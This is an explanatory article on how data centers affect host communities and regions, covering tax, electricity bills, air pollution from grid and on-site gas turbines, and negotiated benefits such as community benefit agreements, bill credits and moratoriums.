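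The difference between neighboring counties can be much larger where one has many data centers. Homeowners in Loudoun County save about $3,400 a year in property tax, while data centers add at most about $108 a year to a PJM household's capacity costs. A homeowner in a nearby county without data centers can pay the same capacity charge without the tax saving.

A project can also benefit its host city while leaving the region as a whole worse off. The St. Louis data center would bring the city about $43 million a year in tax. If the utility served a million households and their bills rose by more than $43 a year on average, the total increase would exceed the tax. The city would still have a reason to approve the project, because it would collect all the tax while its residents paid only part of the increase.

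### Pollution that bills leave out

Electricity bills don't include the harm from power plant pollution. Muller estimates that generating power for US data centers caused $24.6 billion of damage in 2025. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of that, and their harm is spread across the world and over many years. The other $4.6 billion, or 19 percent, comes from air pollution that harms people's health, mainly through early deaths.

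Only a small part of that $4.6 billion is likely to fall on host communities, because the power plants may be far from the data center and fine particles can travel long distances. Damage is greatest in counties with large cities, where more people breathe the air. Houston, Dallas and San Antonio each bear more than $10 million a year. Muller doesn't calculate how much damage occurs in the counties that host data centers.

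The total depends heavily on the value placed on climate damage. Muller uses about $190 per ton of carbon dioxide, and with an earlier federal estimate of about $50, the total falls to $9.9 billion. The total also covers much more than AI. Cryptocurrency mining causes about a quarter of the damage, and Muller attributes roughly $3.7 billion to AI. If AI raised US GDP by 0.5 percent, its damage would equal 2.4 percent of that gain, though the people who breathe the pollution may get little of the extra income.

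Muller assigns each data center the average emissions of its regional grid, so the estimate misses the effect of on-site generators. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to study gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide above the site was about 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. The increase grew as more turbines arrived, and it spread downwind.

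About 116,000 people live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them are across the state line in Tennessee, 76 percent are Black, and 27 percent live below the poverty line. The nearest recently active regulatory monitor for nitrogen dioxide is 25 kilometers away.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Only 18 percent of the deaths occur in Mississippi, and half occur more than about 150 kilometers from the site. The estimate covers only particles that form from the turbines' nitrogen oxides. Because it leaves out ozone, soot that the turbines emit directly, and asthma from nitrogen dioxide, it probably understates the harm to close neighbors.

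Nearly all the estimated harm comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction, equipment that removes most nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Mississippi doesn't require the equipment on these turbines because the state treats them as temporary. Over 30 years, it would prevent damage worth about 1.5 times its cost across all states, but less than its cost within Mississippi. A state that considers only its own residents therefore has little reason to require it.

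### Where companies build

Planned data centers are mostly in sparsely populated areas, but these areas are not unusually poor. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues compared census tracts where developers plan to open sites between 2026 and 2030 with tracts that have no site planned for those years. The tracts with planned sites have a higher median household income on average (about $91,600 versus $85,700), a lower poverty rate (11 percent versus 14 percent), and a slightly larger white share of the population (60 percent versus 58 percent).

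These averages don't rule out cases like Southaven. The economists also caution that they can't tell from their pollution estimates which communities bear the damage. Changes in location account for only about 3 percent of the projected growth in pollution from 2024 to 2030, and the rest comes from building more data centers, so moving data centers to cleaner grids would do little to reduce the total.

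As data centers move to sparsely populated areas, host communities could have less bargaining power. A small county usually has fewer lawyers and planners, as Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues note, and it may be negotiating with one of the world's largest companies. Brookings adds that local leaders have no good benchmark for judging whether an offer is fair. Nondisclosure agreements make it harder for them to learn from each other. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed one, according to the World Resources Institute.

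### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises money or limits on its operations in return for local approval or support. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed one of the first for data centers in late 2025. The terms below come from the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* and from the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of a development agreement with a similar purpose in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

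| Term | Lancaster | Cedar Rapids |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | $10 million each to an economic development fund and a clean energy fund | $18 million to a community fund over the life of the project |
| City tax breaks | None | A 70% property tax rebate over 20 years, worth about $529 million |
| Water | At most 20,000 gallons a day per campus | No limit listed |
| Noise | No louder than existing levels at nearby homes and parks | No limit listed |
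| Jobs | A plan with goals for local hiring | At least 15 workers per phase, with no local hiring goal |
| Enforcement | Court orders, which can halt operations, and a letter of credit for missed payments | 60 days to fix a breach, then suspension, termination or legal action |

The tax rebate matters far more to Cedar Rapids than the community fund. The project could generate up to $1 billion in property tax, of which the city would keep about $471 million after the rebate. If the city could have collected the full $1 billion without the deal, it gave up $529 million and got $18 million back through the fund. The rebate alone would pay off if there was more than a 53 percent chance the company would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The fund lowers that threshold only to 51 percent.

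Lancaster's agreement is stronger, but it has gaps, according to Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development*. The developer can meet the clean energy requirement by buying renewable energy credits, and it promises only good-faith efforts to hire locally. The noise limit may apply to each campus separately, so the two campuses could each comply while their combined noise exceeded the limit. A community group reported that it received the text only two days before the council voted.

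An agreement can also be hard to enforce if the company that signed it has few assets. Developers often create a separate company for each project, and the World Resources Institute recommends that the parent company sign as well. Texas and Tennessee restrict local governments' power to require such agreements. A community group can still negotiate its own, but it would need money for lawyers and technical experts.

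### Bill credits and dedicated funds

Bill credits can reach everyone who shares the utility's costs, while a community fund helps only the host community. Georgia Power agreed to a plan that uses at least $556 million a year from large customers to hold down other rates, according to Washington Examiner's *Georgia Power puts new agreement on the table for data center loads* (2025). The utility has frozen base rates through 2028, and its next rates are supposed to be $8.50 a month lower than they would otherwise be, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Kemp joins Trump effort to shield consumers from data center power costs* (2026). That would save a typical household $102 a year, but bills could still rise if other costs grew by more.

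Other plans direct money to particular groups. A proposed rate settlement for the Pennsylvania utility PPL would make large data centers contribute to a program that helps low-income customers, according to WHYY's *PECO signs agreements with data centers*. Memphis reserves 25 percent of the property tax from AI data centers for public projects within five miles of the centers, so more of the money goes to the people who live with the noise and traffic.

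Some developers offer residents cash. *Want an Animal Shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) reports that NorthPoint Development proposed giving $10,000 to every household in Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, if it could build a large data center for Amazon. Some residents called the offer a bribe. The payment would cover a $67 yearly bill increase for more than a century, but a household beside the site might reasonably want more for years of noise or a less valuable home.

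### Moratoriums as a bargaining tool

A moratorium is a temporary ban on approving new data centers. Officials usually adopt one because their zoning rules don't mention data centers, and they can use the time to set minimum terms before they negotiate. The delay can also improve their bargaining position, since developers want to build quickly.

Frederick County, Maryland, paused new data center development in July 2026 (Gibson, *Frederick County Pauses New Data Center Development*, 2026). Two months later, the county executive, Jessica Fitzwater, announced a $110 million benefit agreement with the developer Catellus (Frederick Pulse, *County Executive Announces $110 Million Community Benefit Agreement*, 2026). The money would have gone to schools, parks, farmland preservation and other projects. Catellus also offered to limit noise at its property line to 55 decibels, below the 70 that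 zoning allowed.

In return, the county would have kept its development rules unchanged for at least eight years and possibly 13, according to WCBM's *Frederick data center deal promises $110M. What does the developer get?* (2026). Frederick Pulse's *County Executive Rejects Community Benefits Agreement* (2026) reported that Fitzwater rejected the developer's application for the agreement less than two weeks after the announcement. Residents will get none of the $110 million unless the two sides reach a new deal. The offer's timing doesn't prove that the pause produced it.

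A local moratorium is a weak threat if the developer has a good site in the next county. Counties could get better terms by agreeing on a shared minimum, or a state could set one for all of them.

New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on data center permits in July 2026. Maine's legislature had passed a statewide moratorium that spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a $550 million project to turn a closed paper mill in Jay into a data center. She signed a separate law that bars state tax incentives for data centers.
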